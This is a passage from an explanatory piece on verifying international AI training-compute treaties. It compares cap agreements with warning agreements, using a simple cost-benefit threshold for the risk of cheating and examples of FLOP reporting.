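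He also imagines a rule requiring developers to declare large runs in advance. Inspectors who found 10,000 chips training an undeclared model in the first week could then demand an explanation. Under a simple cap, the developer could answer that it planned to stop at 9 × 10^24, and nobody could prove otherwise until the last days of the run.

### Warning or a cap

Daley distinguishes a treaty that caps training from one that only requires each side to warn the other about large runs. States can accept weaker records for a warning agreement because they give up less if the records turn out to be false.

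Let B be what a treaty is worth to a state if its rival complies, and L what the state loses if its rival secretly cheats. If x is the chance of cheating, the state does better inside the treaty than outside it when

x < B / (B + L)

A cap could be very valuable, but a state that kept to it while its rival cheated might lose far more. If B is 10 and L is 100, the state should join only if it puts the chance of cheating below about 9 per cent. In the earlier example, a rival's clean record left suspicion at 9.8 per cent, so the state should join only if the record had also passed a physical check, which lowered suspicion to about 5 per cent.

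Under a warning agreement, both states keep developing AI. An honest warning is worth less than a cap, but a state that has kept up its own research loses less if no warning comes. If the benefit (B) is 3 and the loss (L) is 5, the state can tolerate a 37.5 per cent chance of cheating, so the records alone could be enough for it to join.

The records are also likely to be more truthful under a warning agreement, because a developer that reports a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is complying with the treaty, whereas under a cap of 10^25 FLOP it would be admitting a violation. Small errors matter less too. The earlier power reading that couldn't distinguish 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP from 1.04 × 10^25 would be useless for enforcing a cap between those figures, but it would still show a rival roughly how large a run was under way. The host state could then refuse more intrusive measurements without making the record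 worthless.

A state might instead exaggerate its training to look stronger. Recomputation would defend well against this, since the state would have to carry out any run it declared.

The leading state may also have the least interest in giving warnings, even though its warnings matter most. Daley thinks two rivals could both want warnings if neither expects a small lead to last and both fear an expensive emergency race. If a large enough lead would be decisive and permanent, the state that was behind would welcome a warning, but the leader would give away part of its advantage by providing one.
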